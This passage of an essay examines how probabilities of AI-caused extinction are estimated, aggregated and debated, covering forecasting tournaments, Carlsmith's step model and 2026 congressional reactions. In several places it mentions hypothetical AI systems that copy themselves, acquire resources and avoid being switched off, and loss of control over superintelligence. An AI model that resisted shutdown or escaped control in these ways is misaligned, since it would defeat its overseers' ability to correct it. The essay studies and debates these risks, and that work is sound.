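The simulation also assumed that the steps were independent. A commenter imagined two people, Aida, who gives each of six steps a 10 percent probability, and Bjorn, who gives each 99 percent. Aida's total is one in a million and Bjorn's is 94 percent. If we trust them equally, the average is 47 percent. If we choose between their answers separately at each step, as the simulation did, the average falls to 2.6 percent, because nearly all the combinations mix Aida's answers with Bjorn's, and neither of them believes such a mixture. A person's optimism about AI probably does affect all their answers, since it comes from a general picture of how AI will go.

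A third commenter suggested a direct check, which was to multiply each respondent's own answers and compare the results. Bates did so:

| | Geometric mean of odds | Simple mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers mixed between people | 1.6% | 9.6% |
| Each person's answers kept together | 2.3% | 17.3% |

The same 42 people's answers can therefore produce an estimate of 1.6 percent, which would have been a radical change for the fund, or 17.3 percent, which is slightly above where the fund started. The choice of average changes the estimate by a factor of six to eight. Mixing the answers changes it by a factor of less than two, much less than with Aida and Bjorn, because the real respondents were less consistently hopeful or gloomy. Bates acknowledged the effect but didn't think it was large enough to undermine the approach.

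The survey also provides some evidence about the multiple-stage fallacy. Respondents gave an overall probability as well as one for each step, and Bates found that the two roughly agreed. If splitting the question had badly distorted their answers, the product of the steps should have been much lower than the overall probability. But respondents answered everything in one sitting and may have adjusted one figure to match the other. Another commenter expected that the same survey, using a model with many routes to catastrophe, would produce a far higher but equally misleading number. Bates agreed that the model's structure needed its own investigation. The literature search for the essay had found only Carlsmith's steps and ten reviewers' versions of them, and no rival structure.

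### One set of steps, many totals

Anyone who summarizes the reviews of Carlsmith's report has the same problem as Bates. If we treat bounds such as "more than 77 percent" as exact figures, the twelve reviewers' totals have a simple mean of about 17 percent, a median of about 3 percent and a geometric mean of odds of about 1 percent. A journalist could quote any of these as the reviewers' average, and each would give readers a very different idea of what the reviewers think.

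But the averages differ so much only because the reviewers disagree so much. Their judgments on the individual steps changed the total by a factor of millions, far more than any choice of average did. Most of that variation came from disagreement about whether safe AI will be much harder to build than dangerous AI, and whether people could stop a dangerous AI after it had already done serious damage. Carlsmith's steps made both disagreements easy to find but did much less to show what evidence would settle them. When his own total doubled, he published the new one without breaking it down into steps.

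## Two experiments on whether forecasters who exchange reasons come to agree

Carlsmith's six steps showed where his reviewers disagreed, but not whether discussion would have brought them closer. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to improve predictions, has run two studies that brought together people with opposing views of AI risk for weeks or months. If numbers make cruxes visible, these people should at least have learned why they differed.

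### The tournament of 2022

The first study was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. By FRI's later count, it included 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. They answered 172 questions on topics from the cost of hydrogen to human extinction.

In the tournament's four stages, participants made forecasts alone, discussed them in teams with the same kind of forecaster, discussed them in mixed teams, and then read another team's arguments. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the tournament rewarded both accurate forecasts and written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate, so participants had little reason to persuade others of a bad forecast. The rewards suited short-term questions better, because nobody can check a forecast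 about 2100 in time to reward it.

*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) describes a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters discussed their forecasts for four months. The median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. Discussion hardly narrowed this gap, and the paper reported "minimal convergence of beliefs" across the tournament.

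This result is weaker evidence about explicit models than it seems, because participants gave a probability and then mostly defended it in words. A superforecaster who doubted an expert's 3 percent could ask for reasons, but usually couldn't change an input and see how the total changed. Hadshar's rerun of Cotra's spreadsheet later made this possible for timelines, but the tournament had no shared model of extinction.

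Some people blamed the format for the lack of agreement. One participant hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, and another said that discussion within the teams had declined. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before. FRI designed its second study partly to test these explanations.

### Eleven skeptics and eleven concerned researchers

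*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an adversarial collaboration, a study in which opponents work together to find out what would change their minds. FRI chose 11 skeptics from the tournament, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1 percent and had argued their case well. For the other side, it wanted 11 people likely to put the risk of catastrophe above 10 percent. It found them through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and then through a wider search for AI safety researchers and well-informed generalists. Because FRI picked people who disagreed strongly, the gap between the groups doesn't show how far apart experts usually are.

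The study lasted eight weeks in April and May 2023. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours. Participants argued on a forum and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarize the other's views.

Their main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The skeptics' median forecast rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent.

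Even this small change had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them cited the reaction of politicians and the public. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments were starting to discuss regulation. Only one of the six mentioned learning something about the risk itself, which was how often other species had died out after humans arrived.

### How the researchers scored a crux

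Participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. Every two weeks, FRI turned about 11 of the most promising into precise questions, nearly all of which would have an answer by 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four more. For each question, they estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers used those answers to work out the chance of catastrophe if the event didn't happen.

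The study's first score, the value of information, measures how much a person expects the answer to a question to change their own estimate. Even a question about an alarming event can score zero. In the study's public data, Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, a skeptic with the alias Eve gives a 3 percent chance of catastrophe. She thinks serious cyberattacks using AI are 15 percent likely by 2030, but her estimate of catastrophe would stay at 3 percent if they happened, so the question scores zero for her.

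The scores are low even for good questions. In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, a woman puts the risk of a catastrophe at 20 percent. She sees a 35 percent chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If it does, her estimate of the risk rises to 28 percent, and if it doesn't, it falls to 15.7 percent. The question is about as informative as some of the concerned group's best, but its answer would give her only 2 percent of what she would learn by finding out whether the catastrophe happens.

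The second score, the value of discrimination, measures whether an answer would bring two people closer together. Alice and Bob in this table are invented, while Blake and Yael are aliases for a real skeptic and a real concerned participant:

| | Chance of the event | Catastrophe if it happens | Catastrophe if it doesn't | Estimate today |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alice | 1% | 90% | 0.1% | 1% |
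| Bob | 44% | 90% | 0.7% | 40% |
| Blake | 15% | 0.22% | 0.196% | 0.20% |
| Yael | 31.5% | 30.5% | 19.4% | 22.9% |

The event is an almost perfect crux for Alice and Bob. They are 39 points apart only because Bob thinks it is much more likely than Alice does, and they will nearly agree once they know whether it happened.

The best crux the study found was whether METR or a similar organization will conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. A version of this question was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant. Blake and Yael were the median pair for this crux.

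Blake and Yael start 22.7 points apart. If METR finds these abilities, the gap grows to 30.3 points, because Yael becomes much more worried and Blake hardly changes. If it doesn't, the gap shrinks to 19.2. To weight the two cases, the researchers combined Blake's and Yael's probabilities for the event into one of about 22 percent:

expected gap = 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 = 21.6 points

The best crux narrows the gap of nearly 23 percentage points by about one point. Rosenberg and colleagues put the reduction at about 5 percent, or 1.2 points, because they measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale.

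On average, Yael doesn't expect to move towards Blake. Her two possible estimates, weighted by her own probabilities, average 22.9 percent, which is her current estimate. The same is true of anyone with consistent probabilities, since a person who expected to become less worried on average should lower their estimate now. The expected gap shrinks only because the score uses a probability for the event that lies between Yael's and Blake's.

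### Finding a crux and being moved by it

The skeptics' low estimates severely limited how strong a crux could be. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 percent can't consistently expect more than a 10 percent chance of learning something that would raise it to 1 percent. The median skeptic would have raised their estimate tenfold, to 1 percent, if METR found the dangerous abilities, but thought there was only a 1 percent chance of that finding.

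Several popular topics did not matter to the median person in either group. These included whether the American economy would grow by at least 4 percent a year until 2030 and whether the government would require tests before companies deployed AI systems. Settling debates about these questions may not change either side's view of the risk.

A question about much faster growth looked more promising. The concerned group's median forecast was a 43 percent chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in some year before 2070, and the skeptics' was 2 percent. Cotra had built her definition of transformative AI around this kind of acceleration. But if it happened, ten of the 22 participants would have become more worried about a catastrophe and eight less worried, while four wouldn't have changed their estimate. Some thought such growth would show that AI was dangerously powerful,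 and others thought it would show that people had learned to control it. For the median pair, learning the answer would be expected to increase disagreement.

Each group also trusted its own people. The concerned group's most informative question for 2030 was whether at least three of five named AI safety researchers would halve their estimates of the risk. If they did, the median concerned participant would lower their own estimate to 6 percent, and the median skeptic wouldn't change theirs. The skeptics' most informative question was whether the median superforecaster's estimate of the risk of extinction would rise to 5 percent or more.

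Participants were also poor at predicting what would change their estimates. Concerned participants often expected particular new policies to make little difference, yet some lowered their estimates during the study because governments had begun to pay attention. Another question asked about two separate events in which AI kills large and increasing numbers of people. After about ten minutes' thought, the concerned group's median estimate of the chance of catastrophe if this happened was 37 percent. After about an hour's thought on a slightly different version of the question, it was 17 percent, so the extra time turned one of the group's biggest warning signs into a reason for reassurance.

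Finding a crux, agreeing on what it would show and changing one's mind when the answer comes are therefore three different things. The study made real progress on finding cruxes, but the growth question shows how easily people can fail to agree on what a crux would show. Participants' guesses about their own reactions were weak evidence about whether they would change their minds.

### The disagreement that remained

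Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the remaining disagreement to worldviews that go beyond AI. The skeptics started from how slowly the world usually changes, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from what has often happened to other species when a more intelligent one arrived. The skeptics thought many things all had to go wrong for humanity to die out, while the concerned group thought many things all had to go right for it to survive. Soares had made much the same point as the concerned group when he objected to Carlsmith's six steps.

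The two groups' other estimates revealed some agreement that the headline estimates had hidden. The median skeptic gave a 90 percent chance that AI would surpass people at more than 95 percent of economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the median concerned forecaster gave 88 percent. The skeptics gave a 30 percent chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people very unhappy within the next thousand years, and the concerned gave 40 percent. But the skeptics' median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, and the concerned group's was 2045. Many skeptics expected the danger to come later, though someone who saw only the estimates of 0.12 percent and 20 percent might think they dismissed it.

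The researchers inferred the role of worldviews from what participants wrote and never measured how much of the gap worldviews explained. Readers challenged the inference in the comments on Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. One pointed out that a preference for long theoretical arguments is a worldview only if the concerned group reasons that way about other subjects too. Otherwise it could be special pleading for a belief the group is attached to. Another suggested that anyone who predicts a break with history has to offer a theory of why it will happen, whatever kind of argument they normally prefer.

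A third reader noticed that the skeptics' summary of the concerned group's case left out the first point on that group's own list, that survival requires many things to go right. FRI had concluded that the groups understood each other well, and their summaries did match on most points. But the missing point is central to the supposed difference in worldview, and it may be the part of the concerned group's case that the skeptics understood least.

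Small changes of mind also occur in debates outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations. About 34 percent reported that beliefs had shifted, 24 percent reported no shift, and 41 percent said it was complicated. Some of the last group said they had learned when each side's theory holds. Scholars rarely gave up their original theory.

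### The questions that have come due

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. These are the probabilities they had given in 2022 to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
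| AI's score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters had expected AI to win Olympiad gold in 2035, while the experts had expected it in 2030. A reader who had trusted the two groups equally should favor the experts by nearly four to one based on the Olympiad result alone. The other three rows also favor the experts, but the four rows aren't fully independent evidence because they all depend on how fast AI improved in the same few years.

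The experts' advantage disappeared on other subjects. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected far more machines for removing carbon dioxide from the air than anyone built, and the experts were again further off. Across all questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. So the experts may have done better on AI partly because specialists tend to expect a lot from technology, and AI progressed more than these other technologies did.

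The accuracy check can't show whether these results changed either group's views, because participants stopped updating their forecasts in October 2022 and FRI was scoring old answers. FRI also compared each person's accuracy with their estimates of long-term risk and found almost no correlation, so being right about the near future gave little support to either view of extinction.

The second study also suggests that surprises in mathematics, such as the Olympiad result, could have astonished both experts and superforecasters without changing many of their estimates of extinction risk. One of its questions was whether AI would solve new mathematical problems by 2030. The median skeptic put the risk of catastrophe at 0.12 percent if it did and 0.10 percent if it didn't. The median concerned participant's estimate was slightly lower if it did, at 20 percent instead of about 24.

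More of the tournament's questions have deadlines in 2030. The superforecasters gave a 1 percent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, and the experts gave 9 percent. The question about METR and dangerous abilities also runs until the end of that year.

In the meantime, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has begun tracking how opinions change. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced monthly surveys of experts, superforecasters and the public. The panel began with 339 experts. In the early results, they expected AI to have major effects on society by 2040 but disagreed widely about how fast it would advance. In June 2026, FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* repeated a question for the first time, asking again about AI's effect on society by 2040. Repeating questions can show whether opinions move,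 which the accuracy check couldn't. But AI changed a great deal between the two surveys, so a shift wouldn't show that anyone had been persuaded by someone else's reasons.

One question asked the panel's members to predict how the panel would later judge AI's progress, and FRI first presented the answers as if they were probabilities of the progress itself. Someone who expects 30 percent of the panel to call progress rapid isn't giving a 30 percent chance of rapid progress. Outside readers noticed the error, and FRI corrected both the report and the announcement, according to the comments under Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. The blogger titotal then published a full explanation of the error.

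## Extinction probabilities in policy debate

The participants in these studies had weeks to ask each other for reasons, but the two sides' estimates of the risk from AI still differed by a factor of more than a hundred. Politicians and voters usually hear one person's number and no reasons. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the fullest case against basing laws on such numbers. They object to governments using extinction forecasts to restrict what other people may do, but not to academics making the forecasts or companies using them for their own decisions. They also accept that people can put a probability on an event that has never happened.

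### Three ways to justify a probability

A forecaster can try to convince a skeptic with past cases, a theory or a good track record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that all three fail for extinction from AI.

Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and which drivers they count might change the estimate by 20 percent. For AI, forecasters have tried to base estimates of extinction risk on the extinction of other species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these can be used to predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

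Astronomers can use theory to estimate the risk of an asteroid impact that would threaten civilization, though nobody has observed one. They extrapolate from records of thousands of small impacts, and data from nuclear tests help them work out how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. Nobody has a comparable theory of the inventions and politics that the future of AI depends on. Some forecasters start from the computation in a human brain, as Cotra did, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider the assumptions behind this approach much shakier than the ones about asteroids. Estimating when powerful AI will arrive also doesn't establish whether people will lose control of it.

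The remaining reason to trust a forecast is the forecaster's record. If someone who had called many elections correctly announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year, nobody should believe it, because skill at predicting elections doesn't carry over to predicting alien landings. Narayanan and Kapoor see no evidence that it carries over to predicting extinction either.

### The forecaster who never goes below 1 percent

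Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a good record can hide a habit of exaggerating rare risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they forecast. One always reports that probability, while the other never reports less than 1 percent, even for an event with a one-in-a-million chance. They ask how many forecasts it would take for the first forecaster to have a 95 percent chance of getting the better score, if the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent.

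The answer depends on the scoring rule. The logarithmic rule uses the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened, and the Brier rule uses the square of the gap between forecast and outcome. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts with the first rule and a trillion with the second. The forecasters differ on only 1 percent of the events, and never by more than one percentage point, so luck on all the other events hides the difference. If the lowest forecast is ε, their average scores differ by roughly ε² under the logarithmic rule and ε³ under the Brier rule. Halving the difference quadruples the number of forecasts needed to detect it, so:

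forecasts needed ≈ 1 ÷ ε⁴ (logarithmic) or 1 ÷ ε⁶ (Brier)

With ε at 0.01, that makes 10^8 and 10^12.

The numbers are this large partly because the two forecasters forecast different events. If they forecast the same ones, most of the luck would cancel out, and about a hundred thousand forecasts would be enough under either rule. A test designed to catch the habit could need far fewer forecasts. Someone who gives 1 percent to each of 300 unrelated one-in-a-million events expects about three of them to happen. If those forecasts were right, there would be only a 5 percent chance that none happened.

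Ordinary tournaments don't include such a test, though. The 2022 tournament had 172 questions across all its subjects. Even a forecaster who passed the test on floods and coups could be wrong about AI, so the comparison with elections and aliens is the harder objection to answer.

### Why the estimates might be too high

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most errors are overestimates. People who believe AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and their colleagues then reinforce the belief. In the AI safety community, stating a high "p(doom)", or personal estimate of the probability of catastrophe, has become a way to show commitment. Many of the people who take up forecasting also worry about extinction. Published estimates can also anchor later ones, so forecasters may come to agree without having learned anything.

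The blogger titotal argues that people often mistake a high estimate for a humble one. He imagines asking a friend, Ed, how likely the Yellowstone supervolcano is to have a huge eruption in the next 50 years. Ed knows little about volcanoes and doesn't want to sound overconfident, so he says 5 percent. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, which makes Ed's answer about 700 times too high.

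*The basic argument for AI safety* relies on a similar lower limit: reasonable uncertainty should allow at least a 1 percent chance of superintelligence within five years. A commenter replied that the chance for any one decade, out of all possible decades, is far below 1 percent. That may be a sensible prior for a decade picked at random, but large companies have been trying to build superintelligence in very few decades.

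Narayanan and Kapoor's weakest reason is that scoring rules reward an uncertain forecaster for reporting the mean of the possible values, which can be far above the median. But as the dispute over Bates's simulation showed, the mean is the right probability for someone who has to act without knowing which value is correct.

They mention that forecasters may also have reasons to underestimate the risk, but leave those aside because they think the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict people. In their view, a liberal state shouldn't limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government banned the release of AI models that anyone can download, companies and users harmed by the ban could demand an explanation, and a forecaster's estimate of 10 percent wouldn't count as one, even if it were right.

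The source of a probability matters most when officials multiply a guess by a huge loss. The mathematician Timothy Gowers made a similar calculation in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), when he explained why he had joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical AI safety. He reasoned that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 percent, they would save more than eight million lives on average. Nobody has measured the 0.1 percent, and a reduction of one in a million would still come to about 8,000 lives. Gowers was discussing how mathematicians might choose to spend their time, so Narayanan and Kapoor could accept the calculation. A government that used it to ban a technology would have to show where the 0.1 percent came from.

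### Replies to the critique

People who defend these forecasts answer that everyone involved is already making them. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is also a claim about an unprecedented event and has no better record behind it than the numbers they reject. A commenter under their essay argued that if nobody knows the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary. The commenter accepted that governments should choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but asked why they shouldn't also choose ones that help if it is high.

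Refusing to give a number doesn't make inaction the neutral choice. Narayanan and Kapoor's principle protects a company from a rule based on a belief it can reasonably reject. Someone who fears dying because of AI could use the same principle against the belief that AI is safe enough to build. The principle favors neither side unless we first agree that permitting a danger needs less justification than banning it.

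Numbers can also reveal contradictions. Suppose a skeptic puts the risk of extinction at one in a million, sees a 1 percent chance that an AI-assisted cyberattack will black out the American power grid, and says that such an attack would raise the estimate to one in a thousand. These figures can't all be right, because 1 percent of one in a thousand is one in 100,000, ten times the skeptic's overall estimate. Nobody could have caught this if the skeptic had called the risk "negligible" and promised to be "more concerned" after an attack.

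Explicit numbers also let people see how a forecast changes. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 was 34 percent in mid-December 2021, 45 percent in late January and 70 percent on February 11, 13 days before the invasion. Newspaper articles from the same weeks contradicted each other. Because there had been many earlier invasions and the forecasters learned the answer within months, this example is good evidence for forecasting wars but much weaker evidence for forecasting extinction.

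### How the numbers reached Congress

Senator Bernie Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a US Senate bill, would halt the construction of AI data centers until Congress passes laws on AI safety, jobs, electricity bills and the environment. The bill's findings include a statement by Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel-winning AI pioneer, that there is a "10 to 20 percent chance" of AI wiping out humanity. The findings give no time frame or reasoning for this estimate. They also mention Jeff Bezos's plans to automate warehouses and the size of Mark Zuckerberg's data center in Louisiana. The rest of the bill would not have had to change if Hinton had said 2 percent or 50 percent.

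In September, a different number reached a far larger audience. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just quit Anthropic, wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly agreed. Newport's *Anthropic just threatened to kill billions of people* quotes Hubinger's estimate: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Hubinger offered no calculation. He said that the risk from existing models was low and that he worried about AI that might soon improve itself, according to ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026).

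Within days, other people were attributing Hubinger's number to larger groups. On a PBS news program, a reporter retold it as "We think there's a more than 10 percent chance". The News International's *Can we really prevent an AI extinction event?* (2026) called it Anthropic's admission. Care2's *AI Insiders Put the Odds of Human Extinction at 10 Percent*, a petition to senators with more than 29,000 signatures, credited it to insiders in general. The petition's first sentence warns of extinction by 2030, Coxon's date. Readers could easily attach Hubinger's probability to that deadline, which is about six years earlier than his.

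Members of Congress reacted quickly, but mostly without using the number. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, reported that dozens of them called for urgent action. Some promoted bills they already had, such as one requiring an off switch for AI systems. *'This Is an Emergency'* (Common Dreams, 2026) shows that Sanders repeated the warning in words when he announced plans for a new bill. He also invited senators to a private briefing on September 16, according to Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. The planned speakers included Hinton and Ajeya Cotra, who wrote Bio Anchors, so senators could have asked her how such forecasts work.

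The bill that followed would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Some violations could bring 20 years in prison. In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) quotes Sanders's argument that a system smarter than people might act outside their control. The bill is the kind of burdensome restriction that worries Narayanan and Kapoor, but Sanders could defend it without citing a probability. Removing the numbers from the debate would not have settled whether the state may act on a contested belief.

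### Whether a number alarms people more than words

Coxon's post, which gave no percentage, had more than 110 million views when Axios published *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). The article says the warning became "vastly more explosive" after Hubinger's reply. That may be because his reply gave a number, or because a senior scientist still at the company had confirmed the warning.

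The article also says that 10 percent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside an AI company, but that to outsiders it sounds like Boeing's head of safety telling passengers that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (Gold, 2026) argues that most people without technical training assume a figure from someone with Hubinger's title is an expert estimate, although nobody has a record of predicting extinctions. This is the laundering charge again, except that Hubinger had no model and his job title alone made the number look official.

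Some people are skeptical of these predictions. One senior House Democrat told Solender anonymously that people who make extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that was about a thousand times too high for an optimist. They concluded that experts turn vague fears into precise numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears.

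Verbal warnings are no easier to compare. When a researcher asked 23 NATO officers what probability they attached to common phrases about likelihood, their answers for the same phrase varied widely. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that in September, Paul Christiano warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, while Hinton called 10 percent "a not unreasonable estimate". Those words don't show which of the two was more worried. A Google DeepMind engineer who supported Sanders's ban said that existential catastrophe was the "most likely outcome" on the current path. That claim contains no number but is probably more alarming than Hubinger's.

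These are anecdotes, and the experiments provide only some of the missing evidence. Friedman and colleagues found that security officials became more cautious when they read percentages, but the plans they were judging, such as a hostage rescue, involved no threat of extinction. The surveys that titotal cites do concern extinction, but they test how people produce numbers. After researchers changed the answer format and added examples of rare events, the public's median estimate for extinction caused by AI fell from 2 percent to 1 in 30 million, almost as much as the median for extinction in general. Either change could be the cause, but people whose answers move that much are unlikely to have a settled idea of what a 10 percent chance of extinction means.

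### A single figure compared with a chain of steps

The critique applies most strongly to a bare figure such as Hubinger's. Readers can't tell how much of his 10 percent depends on AI improving itself, on alignment failing or on nobody stopping a dangerous system in time. Carlsmith's six steps show how his estimate depends on each assumption. A citizen who expects people to build power-seeking AI and then contain it can point to the step where they disagree, and a legislator can ask which step a bill would make less likely. This provides much of the explanation that Narayanan and Kapoor think the public deserves. They ask forecasters to publish their process and evidence, and praise the 2022 tournament for doing so.

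But splitting the estimate into steps doesn't make the total reliable. Carlsmith's reviewers used the same six steps and reached totals that differed by a factor of millions, and nobody can build a track record of predicting humanity's permanent loss of power. A legislator has no more reason to base a law on Carlsmith's 5 percent than on Hubinger's 10 percent. If a newspaper prints the 5 percent without the steps, its readers are no better off than Hubinger's readers.

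People can check some of the early steps of a model before any catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasting such milestones if the question is precise enough to matter. They agreed with a Metaculus forecast of 96 percent for "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040, but thought it meant little for policy because the question defined parity by exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

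Another commenter on their essay raised a problem with both bare figures and many models. A probability of extinction usually includes a guess about what people will do to prevent it. If astronomers were certain that we would deflect any dangerous asteroid, they would put the risk near zero, but someone would still need to deflect the asteroid. Suppose the risk from AI is 20 percent without a new law and 5 percent with it, and a forecaster sees an 80 percent chance that the law will pass. The forecaster should report 8 percent. Someone could quote that figure as a reason not to pass the law, even though passing it would cut the risk by three quarters. Officials need separate estimates of the risk with and without the law, but hardly anyone publishes estimates of this kind.

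*AI Survival Stories* (2026), the model by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne that Grossi discussed, comes closer to what officials need. It sorts the ways humanity might survive, considers what each would require, and only then derives rough estimates of the probability of doom. A government could use that list to choose what to work on even if it ignored the estimates.

### What officials could use instead

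Forecasters could give ranges, as Hinton does with "10 to 20 percent", but his range is far narrower than the disagreement among experts. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates ran from 0.25 to 12 percent. A range is more useful to officials if it shows how much informed people disagree than if it shows only one person's uncertainty.

They could also decline to give a figure. Yann LeCun, another AI pioneer, calls any estimate a wild guess, but Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) also quotes him as saying that doom is "a lot less likely" than a nuclear holocaust. That comparison is still a forecast, and it is harder to check than a percentage. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer blunt words to figures. They admired the directness of the Center for AI Safety's short public statement on extinction risk, though they disagreed with it.

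They mainly propose that governments choose policies that make sense across many estimates. They didn't respond directly to Hubinger's 10 percent in September 2026, but in an essay published at the time and summarized by The News International, they recommended more work on alignment, human oversight and monitoring in case alignment fails, AI systems that defend against attacks by other AI systems, and plans for restoring essential services afterwards. A government could justify most of these measures by pointing to ordinary cyberattacks.

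Backup plans for the water supply are worth having whether or not the high estimates of extinction risk are right, but they wouldn't stop a superintelligence. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would remain a tool people can control without drastic intervention. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that AI will enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years and overcome any limits people claim it has. To decide whether backup plans are enough, a government has to judge how likely the AI Futures Project is to be right.

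A law can also depend on what an AI system can do. For example, Sanders and Casar's September bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence partly as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. Inspectors could test a system against that definition without agreeing on a probability of doom, though they would have to settle what counts as a broad range. Congress would still have to explain to the companies why building such a system should be a crime.
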